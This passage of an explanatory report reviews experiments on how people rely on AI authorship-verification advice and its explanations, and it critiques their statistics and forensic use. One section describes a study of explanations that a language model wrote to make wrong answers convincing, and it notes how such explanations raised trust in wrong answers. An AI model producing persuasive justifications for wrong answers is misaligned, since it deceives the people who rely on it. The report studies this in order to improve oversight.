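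In a large share of cases, the participants read rationales that had misled the model that wrote them. Bao and colleagues describe the rationales as cues that the model uses "to faithfully generate its prediction", but they don't report testing this or checking whether the cues were in the texts. The rationales were in the prompt for one of Qwen's two choices, so they could have influenced that choice, but this doesn't show that Qwen based it on them.

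The researchers tested whether the rewrites matched the intended styles. A rewrite in Candidate A's style had a similarity of 0.647 to A's sample and 0.433 to B's, and one in B's style had a similarity of 0.566 to B's sample and 0.499 to A's. Each was therefore closer to the sample it was meant to imitate. But participants had to judge which rewrite changed the post less, and the researchers don't report comparing the rewrites with the post. If Llama changed the post heavily in both rewrites, participants would have lacked the main clue.

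### Confidence rose and accuracy did not

In all four groups, participants became more confident after seeing the AI's advice, whether the AI was right or wrong (p < 0.01). Confidence rose most in the two groups that saw rationales. Similarly, longer explanations raised confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' quiz experiment.

None of the explanations improved overall accuracy. In every group, accuracy rose modestly when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. The fall was statistically significant only in the group that saw both explanations, with $t=-4.23$ and $p=0.0003$. Here $t$ is the average change divided by its standard error, and $p$ is the probability of a change at least that large if the advice had no effect.

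That result is solid but narrower than it might seem. The p-value is what one would get by comparing the change in that group of 23 people with no change. When the AI is wrong, any advice that people sometimes follow should lower accuracy, because some people will give up right answers to follow it. It would be more useful to know whether accuracy fell further with both explanations than with the bare prediction, but Bao and colleagues report no test of that.

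They also asked participants after each trial what had influenced their decision. In the group that saw everything, people cited the rationale 134 times, the prediction 121 times and the rewrites 91 times, and reported no influence 27 times. That group had 230 trials, so people must often have named more than one influence. The researchers conclude that the explanations affected people's decisions, but these self-reports are weak evidence because people are often wrong about what persuaded them.

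### Counting who followed which advice

Overall accuracy can hide opposite effects, because an explanation could help people accept right advice and also make them accept wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures that keep these apart. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right:

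$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Neither counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because then nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

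Here is an invented participant who does ten trials.

| AI's answer | First answer | Trials | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 |

In two trials, the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The person corrected the answer in one of them, so the RAIR is 1/2. In four other trials, the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. The person kept the right answer in three of them, so the RSR is 3/4.

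Bao and colleagues define the measures this way in words, but their printed formulas divide by *all* trials where the AI was right (for RAIR) or wrong (for RSR). Those formulas would give this participant a RAIR of 1/5 and an RSR of 3/5. The published results seem to use the printed formulas. The table shows those results with counts that reproduce each of them exactly, assuming groups of 24, 24, 24 and 23 people (95 in total).

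| What the group saw | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | RSR as published | Switched to right advice | RAIR as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 56 of 120 | 0.467 | 13 of 120 | 0.108 |
| Prediction and rationale | 59 of 120 | 0.492 | 17 of 120 | 0.142 |
| Prediction and rewrites | 65 of 120 | 0.542 | 15 of 120 | 0.125 |
| Everything | 37 of 115 | 0.322 | 18 of 115 | 0.157 |

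The published RSR therefore depends partly on how often people were right before they saw any advice. Suppose the prediction-only group was initially right in 75 of its 120 trials with wrong advice, and the rewrite group in 90. Under the original definition, RSR would be 56/75, or 0.75, for the prediction-only group and 65/90, or 0.72, for the rewrite group. The rewrite group would be slightly worse at resisting wrong advice, and its published figure would be higher only because its members had made better first guesses.

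With two candidates, the published RSR is close to people's final accuracy when the AI was wrong, since few people would abandon a wrong answer when the AI had just given the same one. By this approximation, people who saw both explanations ended up choosing the right author in only about a third of the trials with wrong advice, which is worse than the half expected from guessing.

People probably had no mistake to correct in many of the 120 trials, so the very low published RAIR may understate how often they accepted good advice. Bao and colleagues write in an appendix that people also seldom kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, which implies that they seldom began with one in those cases. The main text, however, says that many failed to recover from their first mistakes. If the prediction-only group began wrong in 40 of the 120 trials, its 13 switches would give a RAIR of 0.33.

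Bao and colleagues report no significance tests for either measure. The counts allow a rough check if we treat every trial as independent, though this understates the uncertainty because each person contributed five trials of each kind. On that assumption, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 65 and 56 about a quarter of the time, so there is little evidence for the claim that rewrites support better reliance. Chance would produce a gap as large as that between the prediction-only group and the group that saw everything only about 2% of the time. The differences in RAIR are too small to interpret.

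Other research doesn't settle whether examples such as rewrites help people resist wrong advice. Bao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Chen and colleagues in which examples helped people override wrong predictions about incomes and biographies. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) formally tested the differences in RSR and RAIR and found that people who saw explanations with examples had an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanation. They also had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations.

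Using their measures, Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting the words behind an AI's prediction helped people slightly. They asked 199 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half the reviews. Highlighting raised the RAIR from 0.296 to 0.389, which was on the border of significance ($p=0.05$). The RSR fell from 0.719 to 0.695, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points after people saw advice with highlights and fell by 1.6 points after advice without them, a significant difference ($p=0.02$). People with highlights were still right only 56% of the time.

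### What participants wanted from an explanation

Participants in Bao and colleagues' experiment said they relied mostly on sentence structure, formality, and technical or academic words. These are all harder to check than a comma count, and formality and vocabulary can change with the occasion. The same person may well write formally in a complaint and informally an hour later.

The group that saw both explanations reported the sharpest fall in mental effort and time pressure. The groups that saw only one felt slightly more discouraged. Bao and colleagues suggest that seeing both explanations may have given people a false sense of trust, while seeing only one led them to think critically. This fits the accuracy results, but the experiment does not rule out other possibilities, such as people finding two pieces of agreeing evidence more convincing than one.

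The researchers also grouped participants by what they did most often when they disagreed with the AI, and asked which further explanations would have helped. They conclude that people who relied on the AI appropriately had clear and focused needs, while the others wanted many kinds of help. They therefore recommend explanations that adapt to the user. Their table supports this conclusion only in part. People who mostly followed wrong advice favoured four of the five options, but one of those was "no additional explanation", so they favoured three kinds of help, as many as people who rightly trusted themselves. People who wrongly trusted themselves favoured only two.

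Some of these groups must also have been small. Participants switched to correct advice in only 63 of the experiment's 475 trials, so this can't have been the main behaviour of many of them. Building an adaptive system on these preferences would be premature.

### Descriptions that help when the model is right

Alshomary and colleagues tested the style descriptions that their system borrows from the nearest clusters of other authors. They hired four freelancers, who read a document and picked its author from three candidates. Each task took about 12 minutes, so the researchers used only 40 tasks, 20 with descriptions and 20 without. Two freelancers did each task. They apparently saw a description of each document's style but not the model's choice.

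The table shows how often each annotator was right when the model was right too.

| Annotator | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Average accuracy rises from 0.57 without descriptions to 0.77 with them, which the abstract reports as a 20% improvement. Alshomary and colleagues call the increase significant but report no test. The figures match fractions such as 5/7, 3/7 and 5/6, so each probably covers only six or seven tasks. In that case, the totals are 16 right answers out of 28 without descriptions and 20 out of 26 with them, and chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The two conditions also used different tasks, and those with descriptions may have been easier.

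A more basic problem is that the table leaves out every task the model got wrong. If the model places a document and a candidate close together, the two will tend to share their nearest clusters and get similar descriptions. An annotator could then reach the model's answer by matching the descriptions, without understanding either text. On tasks the model got right, this raises accuracy, but so would anything else that moves people toward the model's answer, including an invented explanation.

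The model was wrong in 20% of the tasks, and annotators failed all of these with or without descriptions. Alshomary and colleagues say that the descriptions either had no effect here or misled people. The results are consistent with both, because people who always fail without descriptions can't do worse with them. If the model's errors were spread evenly over the tasks, overall accuracy was about 46% without descriptions and 62% with them, compared with 33% for guessing. That may be a real benefit, but it came only from tasks the model got right.

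The annotators also agreed with each other much more when they had descriptions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.03 to 0.45. It is calculated as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With three candidates chosen about equally often, $p_e$ is 1/3. A kappa of 0.03 then means agreement on about 7 tasks in 20, and 0.45 means about 13 in 20.

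Alshomary and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the descriptions influenced people's decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better. Two annotators who always pick the candidate with the most similar description will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, even on the tasks where the model is wrong. An organisation that asks two reviewers to confirm a verdict should therefore be wary if both read the same explanation, because their agreement may add very little to the model's verdict. Two reviewers who agree after reading only the texts provide more independent evidence.

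### Checking the model's choice with IXAM

Alshomary and colleagues later compared IXAM, their interactive map, with fixed descriptions of the earlier kind. In a task closer to a reviewer's job, participants saw an unknown author, three candidates and the model's choice, and decided whether that choice was correct. They also gave their reasons and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Three graduate students who knew the field took part. Each did five tasks with fixed descriptions and then five with IXAM. The model was wrong in two of every five tasks.

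| Participant | Accuracy, fixed descriptions | Accuracy, IXAM | Confidence when the model was wrong, fixed descriptions | Confidence when the model was wrong, IXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

In total, the students made 13 right decisions out of 15 with each kind of explanation, a result the researchers call inconclusive. Accepting every prediction would have given 9 right decisions, so the students noticed at least four of the six wrong predictions with each kind. That is encouraging compared with the freelancers, who never overcame the model's errors. But no one did the tasks without explanations, so the students might have noticed the errors just by reading the texts.

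Alshomary and colleagues put more weight on confidence. With IXAM, participants' average confidence was 4.9 when the model was right and 3.2 when it was wrong. With fixed descriptions, it was 4.2 when the model was right and 4.3 when it was wrong. They argue that an explanation of a wrong prediction should make less sense, so lower confidence in those cases is a good sign.

This is not convincing because, according to the paper, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, not in the model's choice. A participant who correctly rejects a wrong prediction has good reason to be confident. With the fixed descriptions, Participant 1 made no mistakes, rejecting both wrong predictions with complete confidence, which is the best possible result. With IXAM, Participant 1 made a mistake and was less sure of their decisions on the wrong predictions. The lower figure could therefore reflect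 either useful doubt about a bad explanation or a less certain understanding of the case. Each participant's figure is also an average of just two ratings.

The participants clearly preferred IXAM. They rated its explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness and the fixed descriptions 1 or 2. The style features that different participants gave as reasons also overlapped more with IXAM (38%) than with the fixed descriptions (3%). But everyone used IXAM second, after practising on five tasks and watching one of its developers demonstrate it. The overlap is also, again, a measure of agreement, and people who pick features from the same tool's lists will naturally name the same ones more often than people who read several paragraphs of prose containing phrases like "vibrant humor".

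### Experts, real stakes and realistic error rates

No one took part in these experiments in the role of forensic linguist, university official or investigator. The graduate students who used IXAM came closest to being experts, but their expertise was in language technology. A forensic linguist might see through a weak rationale that fooled a Prolific participant, or might defer to it after a long day of similar cases. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may differ from experts and that the workers had little at stake. An official whose decision could end a student's degree would presumably spend longer on the texts.

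The error rates were unrealistic too. An AI that is wrong half the time gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it also makes it nearly impossible for advice to improve overall accuracy unless people can tell good advice from bad. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $g$ the accuracy people gain when it is right and $l$ the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The overall change is

$$ag-(1-a)l$$

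If people gain 10 percentage points from right advice and lose 15 from wrong advice, they lose 2.5 points overall with an AI that is right half the time, break even with one that is right 60% of the time, and gain 7.5 points with one that is right 90% of the time. The finding that explanations brought no overall gain therefore doesn't apply to a more accurate system, though the harm done each time the system is wrong may well be similar. The calculation assumes that people would treat both systems alike, but they would probably check an AI less often if it was nearly always right.

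Verification itself remains untested. In Bao and colleagues' task, one of the two candidates had to be the author, so participants only had to decide which sample was closer. A reviewer with two disputed complaints has no second candidate for comparison and must decide whether the similarities are strong enough to indicate a single author, which depends on how common the shared habits are among other writers. Rewrites would also be harder to use, because with one candidate there is only one rewrite, and the reviewer can't compare two versions to see which changed the text less.

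No one appears to have tested how people decide with the explanations from CAVE, LambdaG or residualized similarity. IXAM included Gram2vec's features, but the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of GPT-4o's descriptions. It is therefore still unknown whether exact evidence that people can check by counting helps them more than fluent prose.

Newer studies with human judges address different questions. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues had 214 people judge whether texts came from a person or an AI, and the participants were right about 59% of the time. They could select descriptors to justify their answers, but this had very little effect on accuracy. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), 24 students chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer. They agreed somewhat more often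 when the rewrites differed more in style, though the correlation was only 0.17. Neither study gave participants an AI's authorship verdict with reasons for it.

The explanations have also changed since these experiments. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that current models explain their attributions by content as well as style. One of them, Fable 5.2, named the writer of a peer review 80% of the time when the reviewer had cited their own work, and 17% of the time when they had not. Someone checking the explanation can look up a citation in a minute and see whose paper it is, so people may be much better at deciding when to trust this kind of evidence than a remark about sentence rhythm.

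## Why people accept wrong advice and which designs reduce it

Participants in Bao and colleagues' experiment often gave up a right answer when the AI chose the wrong author, most often when they saw two kinds of explanation. No authorship experiment shows why. Experiments with mazes, trivia, birds and biographies suggest some reasons, but none of these tasks closely resembles judging style.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

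In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. If checking takes about as much effort as the task, many people will accept the advice without doing either.

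Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the studies, the AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path did not clearly change overreliance in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but it reduced overreliance in 50-by-50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, probably because tracing it takes so much work. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

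A rough formula captures the trade-off. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $L$ the cost of accepting wrong advice, and $d$ the share of wrong advice that a check would expose. A check that costs $c$ is worth making if

$$c < d\,p\,L$$

In the maze, $d$ is close to 1, because a path that crosses a wall must be wrong and one that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. Authorship is very different, because no list of shared habits proves that one person wrote two texts, even if every item on it is true.

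Suppose a verifier is wrong one time in five, and a reviewer would spend an hour to avoid a wrong verdict. The verifier's explanation is that both writers put a comma before "but". The reviewer can check this in ten seconds with a word processor, but the result doesn't establish whether the verdict is right. If the check exposes one in every hundred wrong verdicts, it is worth about seven seconds of the reviewer's time, less than it takes to do.

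Another claim in the explanation is that both writers sound resentful. To check this properly, the reviewer has to read both texts and consider how other people with the same grievance would sound, which is practically the original task. If this check takes 15 minutes and exposes half the wrong verdicts, its benefit is worth six minutes of effort. With these invented numbers, a reviewer who weighs only effort and benefit would skip both checks.

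The comma claim would be more useful if the explanation also showed how many of 40 comparable texts by other people have the same habit. Checking it would still take little effort, and would help the reviewer judge the verdict as well as the comment. A reviewer's incentive to check also depends on whom an error harms. A wrong verdict mostly harms the accused, so a reviewer who suffers none of that harm has less reason to check than the formula suggests.

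### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

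The first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with the model. The last two use these rates to estimate how accurate people would be with a model that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they would treat both models alike.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy, model right 50% | Accuracy, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
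| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations without sources raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues stress the overreliance, but these explanations did more good than harm overall. Sources worked better because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

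Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. This difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

The quiz and authorship verification both have two possible answers. But the answer about Brazil can be checked in a population table, while a reviewer rarely has any way to confirm who wrote a complaint. Linking each comment to the passage it describes would make the comment easier to check, but it wouldn't show whether the verdict is right.

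Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of the continent's population, then gave figures that put the share at only about half (213 million of 430 million). People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Without any explanation they agreed about 73% of the time, so the contradictions mainly removed the persuasive effect of having an explanation. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

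Contradictions in an explanation can warn reviewers that a verdict is wrong, which is a problem for verifiers such as CAVE, whose training data excluded inconsistent explanations. In Kim and colleagues' materials, a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. If the same held for a verifier that is wrong 20% of the time, every verdict with a contradictory explanation would be wrong, as would about 16% of those with consistent explanations. Training the model to be consistent without making it more accurate would remove this warning, and every verdict would have a 20% chance of being wrong.

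Twelve explanations are far too few to establish those rates, and CAVE's filter checked labels against verdicts rather than facts against answers. An office could use pairs with known authors to measure how often its verifier's inconsistent outputs are wrong. If they are wrong unusually often, it would be better to leave the inconsistencies in and flag them for the reviewer. If the verifier is already consistent, the office could run it several times on the same pair and flag any disagreement between runs.

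### Examples with known answers

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they judged 16 cases each. Half the participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. They first judged every case alone, then again with advice from an AI that was wrong on six.

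For half the cases, participants saw which features had influenced the prediction, shown as bars for income profiles and coloured words for biographies. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions and the true answers.

| | No AI | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy, biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
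| Kept a right answer against wrong advice, both tasks | – | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice, both tasks | – | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

People who saw examples did better than people working alone and better than the AI alone, which was right on 62.5% of the cases. The examples helped mainly by revealing the AI's mistakes. The AI had misjudged both examples in 23 of the 78 decisions where its advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 where its advice was right. Chen and colleagues reasonably call their numerical analysis exploratory, since the study had 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Everyone judged the cases without the AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

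Like authorship verification, the biography task involves reading short texts, but most people know what a surgeon's biography tends to mention and don't know an unknown writer's habits. A verifier could still use the design by showing two similar pairs of texts with known authors and its verdict on each. If both verdicts were wrongly "same author", the reviewer would have good reason to doubt the same verdict on the disputed pair. The rewrites in Bao and colleagues' experiment couldn't give this warning because they were not past cases with known answers.

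### Explanations that fit a wrong answer

Similar examples can mislead people when they come without the true answers. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify 12 birds, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for half the birds. The advice came with either a written description or three similar photographs without species names. They counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI predicted, even when that prediction was wrong, so they varied what this report calls consistency.

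When the AI was wrong, consistent photographs made experts more likely to give up a right answer. Their relative self-reliance, the share of right answers they kept against wrong advice, was 0.29 with consistent photographs and 0.57 with inconsistent ones ($p<0.01$). The experts apparently took three matching pictures of the wrong bird as good evidence. For written descriptions, the difference was 0.09 in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

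Consistent photographs also helped non-experts, who identified 49% of the birds with them and 37% with inconsistent ones, averaged over right and wrong advice. So consistency helped non-experts follow good advice, but it made experts more likely to accept bad advice. Experts still kept their right answers more often than non-experts did. A forensic linguist may have a similar advantage over an administrator, but has no reference for an unknown author comparable to a birdwatcher's field guide.

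In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations that a language model wrote to make wrong answers convincing. Each of 205 people saw 40 exam-style questions, 10 with right answers and 30 with wrong ones, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. In about 65% of cases, people said their trust came mainly from the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

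On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones (4.98 against 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Judging whether two short complaints share an author is probably more like the hard questions, because most reviewers have little knowledge of their own to rely on.

The study doesn't show that manipulation caused this trust. It didn't test wrong answers with ordinary explanations, which might have been just as convincing. It also measured stated trust, not decisions. Fan and colleagues report that the most trusted explanations combined a neutral tone with statistics, citations or equations. But their ranking lists one combination of techniques twice with different scores, so the exact order is not very reliable. A verifier's rationale could have the same style even if no attacker had manipulated it.

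### Evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance

*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* also reports a favourable result, from an experiment in which 126 people classified images. Explanations shown alongside confidence scores helped people keep their own correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also made them less likely to switch to correct advice when they were wrong themselves. This trade-off might suit a disciplinary panel, where a false accusation does more harm than a missed match, but not an analyst looking for accounts run by the same person. Classifying images is only loosely similar to judging writing style, because most people can recognise what a photograph shows.

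*Believing without Seeing* (2025) studied people who judged whether an AI's answer about an image was right without seeing the image. The closest case in authorship verification is an analyst who reads hundreds of rationales without opening the texts. Adding quality scores to the explanations improved participants' accuracy by 11.1% and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4%. One score measured whether the explanation distinguished the AI's answer from plausible alternatives. An equivalent score for authorship would measure whether the listed habits distinguish the suspected author from other people, which CAVE's explanations don't address.

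### Changing what reviewers see and when

Asking reviewers to judge the texts before they see any advice is sensible, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. Bao and colleagues' participants judged first and still abandoned right answers. Morrison and colleagues also had everyone judge first, so their experiment doesn't show what difference it makes. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who have just stated an answer may be less inclined to follow the AI, even when its advice is good. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research on cognitive forcing, in which designs that made people think harder reduced reliance on right predictions as well as wrong ones. Judging first does at least leave a record of what reviewers thought before they saw the advice, which an office can later use to measure whether the advice helps.

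Highlighting phrases makes a claim easier to check, but reviewers can end up scanning the highlights instead of reading the texts. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". The highlights that Schemmer and colleagues tested on hotel reviews helped only slightly. It would be better to hide highlights until the reviewer has read both texts, then mark where a supposed writing habit is missing as well as where it appears.

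Showing evidence for both verdicts may not be enough to keep reviewers from accepting wrong advice. Chen and colleagues tried something similar, colouring words red if they supported the predicted profession and blue if they supported others. In cases where the AI was wrong and participants had first been right, participants noticed only twice that the evidence was nearly balanced. A verifier should therefore state the balance explicitly, such as "support 0.44, contrary evidence 0.16". Two opposing rationales from a language model could make matters worse, because the reviewer might choose the better-written one.

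Stating uncertainty helps only if it indicates how likely the advice is to be right. Morrison and colleagues found no effect from wording such as "definitely" or "might be", but in their experiment the wording was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. Steyvers and colleagues got more encouraging results in a simulation where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For authorship verification, the stated confidence should be based on results from similar pairs of known authorship, not on the language model's own estimate of its certainty.

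Reviewers should also know the system's error rate on texts like the ones they are reviewing. Morrison and colleagues describe a study by Kim and Song in which people found advice less reasonable when they saw the system's performance. That reaction may be appropriate if the verifier is poor. Knowing the overall error rate can stop reviewers from taking a neat explanation as a sign that errors are rare, though it can't show them which verdicts are wrong.

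### What courts and forensic practice require

US federal judges assess expert methods under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They may consider the method's error rate, the standards for its use, its acceptance among specialists, and whether it has been tested and peer reviewed. These listed factors don't include how convincing the expert's explanation sounds. The expert must also have applied the method reliably to the case. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI expert point out similarities between disputed and known writings, but not say who wrote the disputed ones.

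Many forensic scientists want experts to report a likelihood ratio instead of a verdict. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. For evidence $E$, such as a verifier's score, the ratio is

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{same author})}{P(E\mid\text{different authors})}$$

Suppose a laboratory runs its verifier on many pairs of workplace complaints with known authors. Scores between 0.80 and 0.85 occur for 12% of same-author pairs and 1.5% of different-author pairs. A disputed pair in that range has a likelihood ratio of 8, which means a score in that range is eight times as probable if one person wrote both texts as it is if two different people wrote them.

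A likelihood ratio of 8 means that the result of comparing two texts is eight times as probable if one person wrote both as if different people did. It does not mean that the odds that one person wrote both are 8 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If 200 employees were equally likely to have written an anonymous complaint, the odds that a particular employee wrote it are 1 to 199 before the comparison. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. The expert reports the ratio, and the court combines it with the other evidence.

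A rationale that lists shared habits doesn't provide this ratio, because it doesn't show how common those habits are among other people who could have written the complaint. LambdaG's comparison models measure this for grammar, but its totals still need to be rescaled using pairs of texts whose authors are known. A test collection with only 200 different-author pairs is also too small to support a ratio in the thousands.

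Courts also need the method to be validated under conditions like those of the case. Kiefer and colleagues' results show how much a gap of several years between two texts can matter. A language model's familiarity with the writer may matter even more. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right author for 56.3% of stories by writers it rated as familiar, and for 0.7% of the others. That task was attribution without a list of candidates, but a verifier that recognises famous writers could also be much more accurate on their texts. Tests on published authors would then give a misleading error rate for a case about an unknown employee.

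A verifier's explanation can still help an expert find features to count, and it gives the defence specific claims to challenge. But if a person makes the final decision after reading it, the error rate that matters is that person's, not the verifier's. The laboratory would have to test its reviewers on pairs of texts whose authors are known, both with and without the explanations they will see in real cases, and report how often they are wrong.
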